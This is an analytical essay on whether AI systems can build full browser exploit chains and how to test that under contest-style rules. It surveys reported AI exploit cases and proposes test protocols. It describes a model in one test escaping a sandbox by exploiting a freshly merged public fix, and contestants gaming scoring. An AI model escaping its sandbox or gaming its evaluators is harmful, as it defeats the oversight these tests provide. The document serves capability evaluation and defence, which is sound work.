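In July 2026, the security company Hacktron gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra V8's source code and a list of V8's recent security fixes. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how the model used the fixes to write an exploit for Chrome 149, then a recent version. The exploit escaped the V8 sandbox and ran code in the renderer.

It also opened Calculator, which a properly sandboxed renderer can't do. None of the three stages Hacktron set involved escaping the browser sandbox, so the demonstration probably ran with the sandbox turned off.

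The flaws were already known. Hacktron is the only source for the result, but it has published the exploit so that others can examine it. Over three days, the main agent started 74 helpers, and together they processed about 2.1 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write). Hacktron says the AI needed only "limited nudges", but doesn't count them in the units it used for its earlier experiment.

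In that experiment, about three months earlier and described in *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, Hacktron used Claude Opus to attack the copy of Chrome inside Discord, a chat program. This was a far easier target because the copy was nine major versions out of date and Discord's main window had no browser sandbox. The work took a week and cost $2,283, and the author spent about 20 hours getting the AI out of dead ends.

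Going from 20 hours of help to a few nudges in three months is probably rapid progress, especially since the second target was newer. But each result comes from a single run, and the tasks were different. In July, Hacktron also tried Grok 4.5 and a lower setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, and stopped both when they could no longer make progress outside the V8 sandbox. Either might have succeeded with more time. If the two versions of Sol differ only in how much computing power they may use, as their names suggest, then the larger computing budget explains why only one of them produced an exploit.

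Anthropic has tested the same ability on larger sets of published fixes and counted the failures, which gives a better idea of how often it works than individual success stories do. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits on its own for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes (44%). Given 21 fixes to the Windows kernel without their source code, it built 8 complete exploits (38%) that gave an ordinary user the highest privileges on the machine. Like the ExploitBench results, these rates measure how well the model writes exploits for known flaws.

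The difference between a known flaw and a new one can be very small. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to run code outside a sandbox. In the public source code, it found a fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began and that the installed version did not yet have. The model built an exploit chain starting from that fix and escaped the sandbox.

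As with BlueMoon's Chrome flaws, a contest judge would have to reject this flaw because the fix was public. But the model had no existing exploit to copy, and it had to identify by itself that the fix concerned security. A capability test should rank this result above an exploit for a flaw that researchers have discussed for months, and below an exploit for a flaw the system found without such a lead.

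### The nearest case to an AI-built chain

Anthropic published the strongest claim of autonomy on 27 October 2026 in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, which presents five attack chains that an unreleased version of Claude developed against widely used software. The chain closest to a full contest entry attacked Chrome on a Mac. It combined four flaws, escaped the V8 sandbox and the browser sandbox, and opened Calculator once a page had loaded. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, reports that Chrome was running with its standard settings and that the user had to do nothing further.

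Anthropic says its research on Chrome led Google to assign 62 public identifiers for new flaws, all of which Google had fixed by Chrome 156. Of these, 13 allowed escape from the browser sandbox and 21 could be used to take over the renderer. Google's notes for Chrome 156, released on 20 October, support part of this. ilSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* found that Google credits several flaws in the notes to Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude".

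Google's credit confirms that the flaws were real, but not that the four-flaw chain works or how much of the work Claude did. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that Anthropic published the results itself, that the model isn't publicly available and that there is no evidence that anyone has independently repeated them. Outsiders could rebuild the exploit from Anthropic's description and check whether it runs, but they can't check whether Claude would build it again.

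Anthropic says the whole project took place in "the past few months". Two detailed press summaries, ITHome's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战* and Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), give no cost for the Chrome chain.

According to ITHome, the researchers wrote an initial prompt, after which Claude found the flaws and wrote the exploit code by itself. If that account is accurate and complete, the chain meets the definition of AI-built, except that nobody entered it in a contest. Other accounts are slightly more cautious. ilSoftware.it writes that Anthropic claims a model can do much of the work with "limited" human intervention, so people may still have chosen which of the many flaws to develop or restarted failed runs. Even limited help can be decisive, as Calif's four-word hint was.

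The other four chains would have had more trouble at Pwn2Own, in ways that illustrate how much the contest's conditions exclude:

- The Safari chain let a hostile website read data from other sites, including cookies and browsing history, but didn't run code outside the browser.
- The Android attack extracted photos from a locked Pixel 9, as Ticong (2026), in *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms*, also reports. The attacker needed to have the phone and connect to it by USB.
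- The Windows attack could crash a server repeatedly, but gave the attacker no control over it.
- The Linux attack gave the highest rights on a server over the network, without a password. It took 53 minutes to run.

The Linux attack may be the most serious of the five, but the contest's ten-minute limit would have ruled it out. The attack also works only on servers running a particular network feature.

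Some details of these four are still unsettled. Mynavi News notes that the public record for the Windows flaw lists a different component from the one Anthropic describes, and that The Hacker News couldn't find the Android fix in public records.

Anthropic had made a similar claim six months earlier, in April, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, Mythos Preview exploited flaws in every major browser and chained several to escape both the renderer and operating system sandboxes. With OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, two competing developers have now described AI systems that find new flaws and chain them. That makes the general claim more believable, although both were testing their own products.

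### The cases against Pwn2Own's conditions

The table compares the main cases against five contest conditions. "One command" means a single action, such as opening a web page, runs the whole attack. DEVCORE's Edge chain, built without AI, is included for comparison.

| Case | New flaws? | Fully patched target? | Full sandbox escape? | One command? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEVCORE, Edge (no AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ZDI and Microsoft |
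| DEVCORE, Exchange | Yes | Yes | Not applicable; full control of the server | Yes | ZDI and Microsoft |
| Xint, Pixel 10 | Unknown whether all were | Yes | Unknown | Yes | ZDI and Google |
| XBOW, Chrome | Yes | Probably; shown on Chrome Beta | Yes | Yes | Google |
| Calif, Chrome | Yes, when found | Unclear | No, stopped in the GPU process | Unknown | Google, at least for the flaws |
| Hacktron, Chrome | No | Recent version, perhaps not the latest | No, renderer only | Apparently | Nobody known |
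| Anthropic, Chrome | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Google, for the flaws |

XBOW's chain comes closest to a valid contest entry among those built outside the contest. Its one weak point is that Dolan-Gavitt's published demonstration uses Chrome Beta, the test version that users can install before a general release, while ZDI would have installed the ordinary version. However, XBOW estimated that about a billion people using Chrome on Windows were potentially exposed, according to Playtech, which makes sense only if the flaws were in the ordinary version too.

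Calif's case is "unclear" for a different reason. Calif completed its chain in May, but the set-up it gives readers uses the V8 version from Chrome 146, and Hacktron's figures imply that Chrome 147 was already out in April. Calif may therefore have demonstrated the chain on an older version, perhaps because Google was already fixing the flaws Calif had reported.

Hacktron's exploit does not meet the contest's conditions because it used published fixes and never left the renderer. The use of published fixes matters more for judging the AI, because Hacktron told it where to look, although escaping the V8 sandbox is still difficult.

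None of the Chrome cases had to meet ZDI's time limit with a judge watching. XBOW's and Anthropic's chains would probably have met it, since XBOW's opened Calculator from an ordinary web page and ITHome reports that Anthropic's took a few seconds. Reliability, at least, seems to be no obstacle for Calif. Its exploit was too unreliable when it first worked in May, but a couple of weeks of occasional tuning raised its success rate to about 100%, by Calif's own measurement.

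No AI-built entry is publicly known from the 2026 Berlin or Ireland contests, but there could have been one, since contestants don't have to disclose their tools.

### Who describes the human share

Almost every account of what people contributed to AI-assisted exploit chains comes from a company that sells security services or AI models. These companies have different interests, so they may not all exaggerate what the AI did.

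DEVCORE sells the work of expert human researchers, so it has a reason to describe AI as only a supporting tool. In a press release that promotes one of its services, it argues that AI still needs skilled people to guide it. XBOW has the opposite incentive, because it sells AI. Dolan-Gavitt is more believable when he stresses how much his team relied on human judgement, because this makes his company's product sound less capable. Anthropic sells Claude, and Mynavi News reports that the company's announcement ends by offering security staff access to its models. Anthropic's claim that people did very little therefore needs more outside evidence than XBOW's claim that they did a lot.

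Calif says it began the project for fun and had no financial motive. A better reason to trust its account is that it is unusually specific about failures, including the hint that Claude needed.

Even honest accounts are hard to compare because companies describe human help differently. Hacktron's author says he taught Claude Opus nothing about exploitation and that his job was "purely operational". He spent 20 hours recognising when it was going in circles, ending hopeless sessions and steering it toward better approaches. XBOW's researchers also redirected searches, and Dolan-Gavitt counts that as part of their expertise. Deciding that an approach is hopeless takes judgement, which an AI system working alone would have to supply itself.

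XBOW's logs may already contain better evidence. They are complete enough to reconstruct the company's spending over the six days. If they also record the researchers' instructions, an independent expert could count how often people intervened and see which interventions led to the discovery of one of the three flaws.

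## How to run an AI test on contest rules

Testers who control every run from the start don't have to work out later from a company's logs how much people helped. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, has held two hacking contests for machines in which nobody could help once play began. Neither required a full exploit chain, but both offer rules a tester can copy and mistakes to avoid.

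### Two contests that barred human help

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven systems attacked each other's servers and defended their own for 96 rounds. The rounds took just over nine hours, according to the times in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The targets were small network programs that the organisers had written with deliberate flaws.

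In *House Rules* (2018), Price, Zhivich and colleagues describe the scoring they designed. For each program, they multiplied three numbers: how well the system's own copy still worked (0 to 1), whether any rival broke into it (1 if so, 2 if not), and how many rivals the system broke into (1 for none, 2 for all). A system that did nothing could therefore earn 2 of the 4 possible points on a program that nobody attacked. Competitors broke into only 20 of the 82 targets. Mayhem won even though it was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds, as Computerworld reported, so the final ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at writing exploits.

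The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software written in C and Java. The organisers planted most of the flaws, and the systems had to find and repair them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that seven finalists' systems worked on 53 projects for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports that the rules prohibited human interaction.

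A repair earned up to six points and proof of a flaw earned up to two. Both values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. Teams could earn more by correctly matching proofs to repairs, and they lost points for inaccurate work. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7.

These results are weak evidence about whether AI can build full chains. To prove a flaw, a system only had to supply an input that made the software crash or fail in a similar way. It didn't have to take control of memory, run its own code or escape a sandbox. The organisers provided harnesses, small programs that pass an input straight to the code under test. The systems also repaired flaws, which an attacker doesn't need to do. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail, could find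 34 of the 63 planted flaws when given the right harness. The Cyber Grand Challenge came closer to exploitation, since its systems had to control a crash precisely or read secret data, but its programs were far simpler than a browser.

Theori (2025) announced that its system had found 34 vulnerabilities in "real-world software" without human intervention, but many of the flaws had been planted in that software for the contest. ARPA-H, the health agency that helped organise the contest, counts 18 real flaws found by all the teams together (*Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*), while Zhang and colleagues count 25. Even on the higher count, at least nine of Theori's 34 must have been planted. The total also doesn't show how many of the 34 an attacker could have exploited.

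### Step 1: Agree terms with the vendors

The testers need written permission from any vendor whose terms restrict this kind of work. They also need agreement on who receives the flaws, when the testers may publish, and how the vendor will show which flaws it already knew about. The test can follow the contest's rules on handover to vendors and the disclosure period, but the ownership rule has to change so that the testers can keep the exploit and let an independent expert examine it.

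Testers who do five runs at once on separate networks can report each flaw as soon as they confirm it. If they instead did the runs one after another, for two weeks each, and held back every flaw until the last run finished, a serious flaw from the first could stay unreported for two months.

Some vendors also make AI systems, so they could end up judging their own models. Google, for example, should not be the only judge of whether its Gemini model has broken into its Chrome browser, and the testers should name a second judge in advance. If they don't settle the terms with vendors before the test, a vendor may object to publication, which would leave a target out of the results for no technical reason.

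### Step 2: Choose the targets before any run

Pwn2Own contestants pick their own targets. In an AI test, the testers should pick them and give the list to a third party before the AI system sees any of them. The testers can keep the contest's definitions of each target and of what counts as breaking into it.

The list should include targets the testers expect the system to fail on and others they expect it to pass. One possible list of eight, all from the 2026 contests, is:

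- Chrome, Firefox and Safari, each with a sandbox escape
- remote attacks on the Pixel 10 and the iPhone 17
- Hyper-V
- local escalation on Windows 11
- a Brother printer

The printer and the Windows escalation are probably the easier tasks. If a system fails even those, its score of zero on the iPhone is hard to interpret, because the test equipment may be at fault. The iPhone and Hyper-V tasks leave room for later systems to improve. Edge is left out because it shares so much code with Chrome that the two results would largely repeat each other.

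Testers can also plant flaws themselves. The AI Cyber Challenge organisers based most of their planted flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh so that models couldn't recall them from training. Testers know that a program with a planted flaw contains something to find, which they can't know about a real browser. But a planted flaw can be unnaturally obvious. Zhang and colleagues mention backdoors labelled with the word "flag", which a coding agent could simply delete. One planted chain would be a useful check on the equipment, but the main results should come from real flaws.

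A badly chosen list produces a column of all zeros or all successes, and then nobody can tell whether next year's system is better.

### Step 3: Fix the versions and the start date

ZDI uses the latest software on the day of the contest. For an AI test, the testers should use the latest build on the start date and keep it for every run. They should also record what source code they supply, since the task is easier with Chrome's source than with only the compiled program.

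The AI system needs a fixed version too, including the prompts and tools around the model. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required teams to get any custom model approved at least seven days before a round and to supply everything the organisers needed to reproduce it. If a commercial developer refuses to hand over its model, it can instead promise in writing not to change it during the test.

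If either version changes halfway through, the success rate may differ between early and late runs, and the testers will be combining results from two different tests.

### Step 4: Set the development budget

An AI test should set a development budget that covers money, time and human help. This is the largest addition to the contest's rules, which do not limit development.

The budget depends on which attackers the testers are worried about. A lone criminal might spend a few thousand dollars on an exploit, while a government could spend millions. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, or about $2,500 for each of the 53 projects. That was enough to find many flaws but is probably too little to build a browser exploit chain.

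The testers can learn about smaller budgets at no extra cost by recording what each run has achieved after spending $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000. These results only approximate what a smaller budget would achieve, because a system told it has $40,000 may spend its first $5,000 differently from one told it has only $5,000. The testers should calculate spending at the developer's public prices, as DARPA did, and also record how much computing each run uses, since prices change.

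A time limit does little without a spending limit, because a developer can get results faster by paying to run more copies of the AI. Fourteen days is a reasonable starting limit for a browser, because XBOW's experts and AI agents built their chain in six.

To support a claim that AI built an exploit, the run should include no technical help from people. Testers who also want to know what the system adds to an expert's work can do a second set of runs with, say, 20 hours of expert help, and report those results separately.

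DARPA ignored anything a system submitted after its money ran out, and an AI test should do the same. The testers should also report how much each run left unspent. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, 38% of the $945,000 available to the seven teams, and some of their systems had stopped working partway through. If a run fails with most of its budget left, the testers should find out whether the system stopped on its own or crashed before they attribute the failure to a lack of ability.

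### Step 5: Isolate the test network

Pwn2Own contestants bring their own laptops and may have used the whole internet for months beforehand. An AI test should not allow open internet access, because the system may look up a fix that developers published an hour earlier, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Irregular's test, or attack someone else's machine.

The AI Cyber Challenge let competing systems connect only to the scoring service, approved language models and whatever they needed to build and run the software. For a test of full exploit chains, the testers can put the build tools on the test network beforehand and remove outside access to them. They also need to turn off automatic updates, or the target may change during the test.

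Most leading models run on computers their developer controls, so the test needs an open connection to those computers. The testers should route that connection through a single machine that allows only traffic to and from the model and records all of it. The developer's staff might still see a new flaw in the model's answers or give the model a hint. A contract can forbid both, but running the model on the testers' own hardware is much safer.

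A leak may show up in the exploit. If the exploit uses a flaw whose fix became public after the start date, the testers should check the network records before crediting the system with discovering the flaw.

### Step 6: Log every human intervention

The contest bans people from touching the exploit during an attempt. An AI test should extend that ban to the whole time the AI is developing the exploit. DARPA enforced its version by cutting off each team's access to its system as soon as a round opened, which is much more reliable than asking people not to touch anything.

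Some interventions will still be necessary, such as replacing a broken phone. Testers should log the time of each one, who intervened, the exact words or commands they used, what the system was doing just before, and what it did next. Choosing which unfinished exploit to continue counts as help, and so does restarting a run because it looked stuck. The system itself should choose which exploit to submit.

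The log should also cover the preparation. Nobody helped the systems during the AI Cyber Challenge final, but experts had been given two years to build them. One team's system had 53 components, and five of the seven teams had collected useful inputs in advance. Such preparation is legitimate if it is general. But if the developer's staff know that Firefox is a target, they can write a supposedly general tool that looks in the right part of Firefox. The testers should therefore take a copy of the whole system before they reveal the targets.

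Logs also need to be complete enough for researchers to work out why a system succeeded or failed. DARPA collected records from the systems mainly for live monitoring and scoring, and teams uploaded only some of their logs. Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't tell afterwards why a system had found or missed a particular flaw. A test of exploit chains should save the model's inputs and outputs, the commands it ran and regular snapshots of its files.

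Hidden human help may show up as a pattern in the results. If most successes come within hours of an intervention, or only in runs that one engineer supervised, the system probably needed that help.

### Step 7: Run the system several times on each target

Zero Day Initiative lets a contestant register only once per target and use each vulnerability only once. An AI test has to drop both rules. Each run should start from the same saved state, with the full budget and no memory of other runs. If five runs all find and exploit the same flaw in Chrome, that counts as five successes. The testers should still report the number of different flaws, because fixing that one flaw would break all five chains.

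The testers also need a rule for breakdowns. Trail of Bits and Theori were both doing well in the AI Cyber Challenge until their systems stopped producing results partway through. The lowest-scoring system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw and then crashed after running out of resources. These breakdowns should count as failures in a test of what a product can do unattended, but testers who want early warning of a dangerous ability should be more cautious about counting them that way, since an engineer might fix the crash in an afternoon. A sensible rule is to repeat a run only if the testers' own equipment failed, and to label other interrupted runs "stopped early" so that they aren't confused with runs that finished and found nothing, which also score zero.

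### Step 8: Demonstrate each exploit in a contest-style window

An AI test can keep the contest's three ten-minute attempts and one-command launch, but it should drop the repair time. An unreliable exploit can still succeed within three tries, so the testers should then launch each exploit another 20 or 30 times.

The AI system should have a copy of the judges' checking program while it works. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw caused a crash only on the second execution. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems tested theirs once, saw no crash and discarded a valid proof. Similarly, the Cyber Grand Challenge's organisers let teams try out the performance scoring but never clearly stated what it measured, partly to stop them from gaming it, and some teams guessed wrong.

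The secret that the exploit must fetch should be too long to guess, such as 16 random bytes. In the Cyber Grand Challenge it was only four bytes, and one team sent random guesses whenever it had no working attack. One of those guesses was correct.

If an exploit worked throughout development but fails every launch in front of the judges, the two copies of the target probably differ.

### Step 9: Have the organiser and the vendor verify the result

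ZDI and the vendor can run the same checks they run at a contest, with an independent expert to settle disputes. The expert should also read the exploit, because automatic checks can accept invalid work. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write repairs for the planted flaws. Of the 110 repairs that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 46 (42%) were wrong. Reviewing them took two person-weeks. An exploit could similarly pass by reading the secret from the testers' equipment instead of breaking into the target.

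Before the first run, someone should try to cheat the scoring. Price and colleagues did this for the Cyber Grand Challenge and changed several rules as a result, but they missed a way to cheat. One team added endless loops to its attacks, which could slow its rivals' servers and lower their scores.

A mistake at this step looks like a success. The warning sign is a written report that describes a different route into the target from the one the exploit uses.

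### Step 10: Publish failures with successes

ZDI already announces failed attempts on stage. Testers should do this too, and should also report the failures that happen in private. They should publish every target and every run, including runs that stopped early.

They should also decide in advance what to divide by when calculating success rates and costs. DARPA reports that the teams found 86% of the planted flaws, while its stage presentation gives 77%. Both figures seem to describe the same 54 flaws, divided by 63 for the first and 70 for the second. DARPA also gives an average cost of $152 per successful task, but it counted every successful proof, repair, assessment or match as a task. Dividing the $359,000 by 54 gives about $6,600 per planted flaw found, though that money also paid for repairs and for finding real flaws.

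If the published results include only the targets on which the system succeeded, readers can't work out a success rate at all.

### What eight targets would cost

Suppose the testers use the list of eight targets, with five runs each and $40,000 a run. That makes 40 runs and $1.6 million.

The $40,000 figure comes from XBOW's Chrome project, in which human experts also directed the work. A system working alone might waste more money on dead ends, but attacking a printer should cost much less than attacking a browser. The total leaves out the testers' salaries, the phones and the judges' time. A trial run on a spare target would add $40,000 and is probably worth it, because DARPA's three unscored rounds exposed faults that would otherwise have spoiled the final.

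Five runs are still very few. A system with a success rate of *p* on one target fails all five runs with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 5% when *p* is 45%. After five failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore 45%. The table shows how slowly this bound falls as the number of failed runs grows.

| Runs on one target, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Cost for one target | Cost for eight targets |
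|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $200,000 | $1.6 million |
| 10 | 26% | $400,000 | $3.2 million |
| 29 | 10% | $1.16 million | $9.28 million |

If all 40 runs fail, the testers can also say that the average success rate across the eight targets is below about 7%. But the average could be that low even if the AI had an alarming 45% chance of success on Chrome and none on the other seven. Testers with a fixed budget of $1.6 million who care mainly about browsers should consider testing four targets with ten runs each.

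A single success is more informative than a single failure because it proves that the system can do the task at least sometimes. One success in five runs gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the success rate. One success may be enough for a capability threshold, so the testers could stop there and save the rest of the money.

### A human comparison group

Two successes out of five on Firefox are hard to judge unless people attempt the same targets. Contest results can't provide that comparison, because nobody knows how long the contestants worked or how many gave up.

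A full comparison would be expensive. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a Chrome chain used to take 500 to 750 working days of expert time. One attempt at each of eight equally hard targets would take 4,000 to 6,000 days. At an illustrative $1,000 a day, that would cost $4 million to $6 million, and five attempts at each target would cost $20 million to $30 million.

A cheaper design gives human experts the same budget as the AI system. At $1,000 a day, $40,000 buys 40 expert days, or two people for four weeks. Five pairs on each of two targets would take 400 expert days and cost $400,000. Most pairs would probably fail to build a browser chain in that time, so one of the two targets should be easier, such as the Windows escalation.

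The experts should start on the same date and from the same software, and promise not to use flaws they already know. They should get a prize for each working exploit. Otherwise, someone who finds a valuable flaw has a reason to keep it secret and sell it later, and the human group will look weaker than it is. If the testers can spare another 400 days, a second group could use the AI system, which would show how much the system helps experts.

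An automatic baseline is far cheaper. Zhang and colleagues recommend that contest organisers enter a simple system of their own. A team that found half the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge would have done no better than their fuzzer, a standard tool. In a chain test, an older model with the same tools and budget could serve as the baseline.

### Where to hold the test

The testers could enter the AI system in the public contest, ask the organisers to run a separate track for machines alongside it, or hold a closed test and pay the contest's staff to judge it.

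| Setting | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Highest, with the same judges and deadline as human contestants | Poor, with one entry per target | Low, since judging is free | Strong for the exploit, none for how it was built |
| Machine track | High | Fair, with several systems on the same build but probably few runs | Highest for the organisers | Strong if the organisers run the systems |
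| Closed test | High if the software is current | Best | High for whoever commissions it | Depends on who pays and who may publish |

The public contest suits a developer that wants to prove one exploit is real. It can't give a success rate, because the developer gets only one entry per target.

A machine track would be the best way to compare developers, since all their systems would be tested on the same software in the same week. It would also take the most work. The AI Cyber Challenge organisers spent three months on internal trials before the first practice round for teams. Organisers would also need to take care to stay independent of the developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for AI Cyber Challenge teams to spend on the donors' models, which seems harmless when the contestants are universities and security companies but would be awkward if the donors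 were competing.

The closed test is the best choice for deciding whether a system has reached a capability threshold, because it is the only format in which the testers can control the budget, the network and the number of runs. Its weakness is that the public sees only what the testers release. The developer should therefore pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and the contract should let the testers publish without the developer's approval.

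The testers can't easily get the benefits of both a closed test and Pwn2Own by entering the closed test's best exploit in the contest. By then ZDI and the vendor would already know about the flaws it uses, so the entry would count as a collision.

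## What a public AI result would establish

Suppose a laboratory announces that its model has won Pwn2Own's prize for escaping Chrome's sandbox. Different people will take that announcement to mean different things:

1. A working exploit exists.
2. The AI contributed to it.
3. The AI built it.
4. The AI can build such exploits repeatedly.
5. It can do the same to other targets.
6. People without expertise could do it with the AI.
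7. The AI can do it at a cost that attackers would pay.

A contest win proves only that the exploit exists. If the laboratory can show that its AI builds such exploits repeatedly, it has also shown that the AI built this one. Whether the AI can exploit other targets, whether it would help novices and how much it costs to run are separate questions. For example, a system could be cheap to run and still be useless to a beginner.

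### The evidence each claim needs

The contest's judges and Google can confirm that the exploit worked on the day and that neither of them already knew about its flaws. But the term "sandbox escape" can mislead, because a laboratory could truthfully use it to announce only the second half of a chain. The contest's sandbox escape prize requires a full chain. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* uses the same term for some of the flaws that Anthropic's model found in Firefox, but those reports assume the attacker has already taken over the restricted process with another flaw.

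The judges can't tell whether AI contributed to an exploit. DEVCORE won two of its prizes in Berlin with AI's help in one case and without it in the other, and the public knows which was which only because the company said so. Dated transcripts of the model's work would show whether it contributed and how much. The amount matters more, because even a model that only tidied up the code has contributed.

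To show that the AI built the exploit, the laboratory needs complete logs from the model's first contact with Chrome to the finished exploit, including everything people typed. A model may build some parts of a chain alone and others with human help. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, without help, found ways to read and write memory in several browsers and combined them. Anthropic's staff then worked with the model to make the attacks more serious. In one case, this produced a web page that could write directly to the operating system's kernel, so the full chain was AI-assisted.

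Showing that a result is repeatable requires several fresh runs against the same version of Chrome, with the failures published. A laboratory that ran its model many times before the contest will already have records of some of these runs.

Success against Chrome is weak evidence about other targets, even similar ones. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen exploits that each chained two to four flaws to give an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. It also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. To support a broader claim, the laboratory needs results from a varied list of targets fixed before testing.

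Testing the claim about novices would require a trial in which one group of people with no security training gets the model and a similar group gets ordinary tools, with both working on the same target. Carlini and colleagues offer only an anecdote. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. But engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of them tried or failed.

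The laboratory should also specify whether the novices used the public version of the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work. A beginner might therefore get much less help from the public version than from one without safeguards.

The laboratory should publish what it spent on the whole search, because an attacker who needs a particular exploit has to pay for the failed runs too. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost less than $50. That was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. The full search also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost of finding that one flaw lies between the two figures.

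### One success in 40

If the laboratory tried 40 targets in private, succeeded only against Chrome, and entered that one exploit, the public would see one success in one attempt rather than one in 40.

A weak system can easily produce a single announced win. If it has a 2.5% chance against each target, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 40 tries with probability 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%. A strong system that breaks half of all targets is almost certain to succeed at least once in the same number of tries. The announcement is only about 1.6 times as likely from the strong system as from the weak one. Someone who initially thought the system equally likely to be weak or strong should be 61% confident that it is strong after seeing the announcement.

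If the laboratory had named Chrome as its only target before starting work, the same win would be much better evidence. The strong system would have a 50% chance of success and the weak one 2.5%, so the win would be 20 times as likely with the strong system. The same person should then be 95% confident that the system is strong.

The laboratory could also name all 40 targets in advance and publish every result. Readers would then see one success in 40, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 13% for the success rate on targets of that kind. Registering for Pwn2Own doesn't prevent selective reporting, because contestants can wait until they have a working exploit before they name a target.

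A laboratory may not want competitors to see its target list before the test. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone alters the document. If it did this before the first run, it could prove later that it had not dropped the failures. It would need to add random text to the list before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could guess the likely products and check each guess against the hash. Anthropic has published hashes for many of the unpatched flaws it found, so anyone can later check that it reveals the same documents it had in April. Those hashes prevent later editing but not selection, since Anthropic could have published them only for its successes.

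The laboratory also has to fix the number of runs per target. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws without automatic reminders and on 16 with them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) count 21 in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* by combining the two sets of runs, which probably explains why Infosecurity Magazine also reported 21. All three counts are correct, but the combined one gives the model six tries at each flaw instead of three.

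Anthropic has published some of the counts that readers need. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws to demonstrate how it exploits them. The model chose 40 that looked promising and built working exploits for more than half of those. The team then wrote up two of the exploits. Without the counts, a reader of those two accounts would not know that the model chose which flaws to attempt, and might think it always succeeds.

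### If no AI-built entry wins

A contest without a known AI-built winner gives very little evidence of what AI can do. Laboratories might not enter, since Google's own programme pays more for a full Chrome chain than Pwn2Own does, and they may prefer to report flaws privately and get them fixed sooner. ZDI also limits the number of places.

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in every major browser. Pwn2Own Berlin began 37 days later, and nobody entered against Chrome. If Anthropic's claim was true, it would have been wrong to conclude from the empty Chrome category that AI couldn't attack Chrome.

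Suppose there is a 10% chance that a laboratory with a capable system would enter, win and disclose that AI had built the exploit. If no such win is disclosed, someone who was 50% confident that a capable system existed should lower that to 47%. The 10% is only an illustration, but the true figure would have to be much higher for the absence of a disclosed win to be strong evidence that no capable system exists.

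A failed attempt is more informative if the laboratory publishes how hard it tried. Mythos Preview's failure to exploit Linux over a network is useful evidence because Anthropic reported several thousand scans and explained that the kernel's layers of defence had stopped the model. But the result was soon out of date. By October, Anthropic had claimed that an unreleased Claude model took full control of a Linux server over a network, although the server had to be running a particular feature.

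Irregular also reported that Astra left 140 of the 226 challenges unsolved, including all seven in the hardest group. If those seven are typical of very hard targets, the 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate against such targets is 35%. Irregular's summary doesn't give the budget for each challenge, so readers can't tell whether more time would have helped.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models even during development.

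On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused work on the model that didn't meet its new security controls. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released more of the evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

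The test most like a contest entry was an attack on a widely used browser that OpenAI doesn't name. Astra received the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and a goal, and it could run up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts were allowed to supervise it for safety and check its results, but not to give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, it had an exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox.

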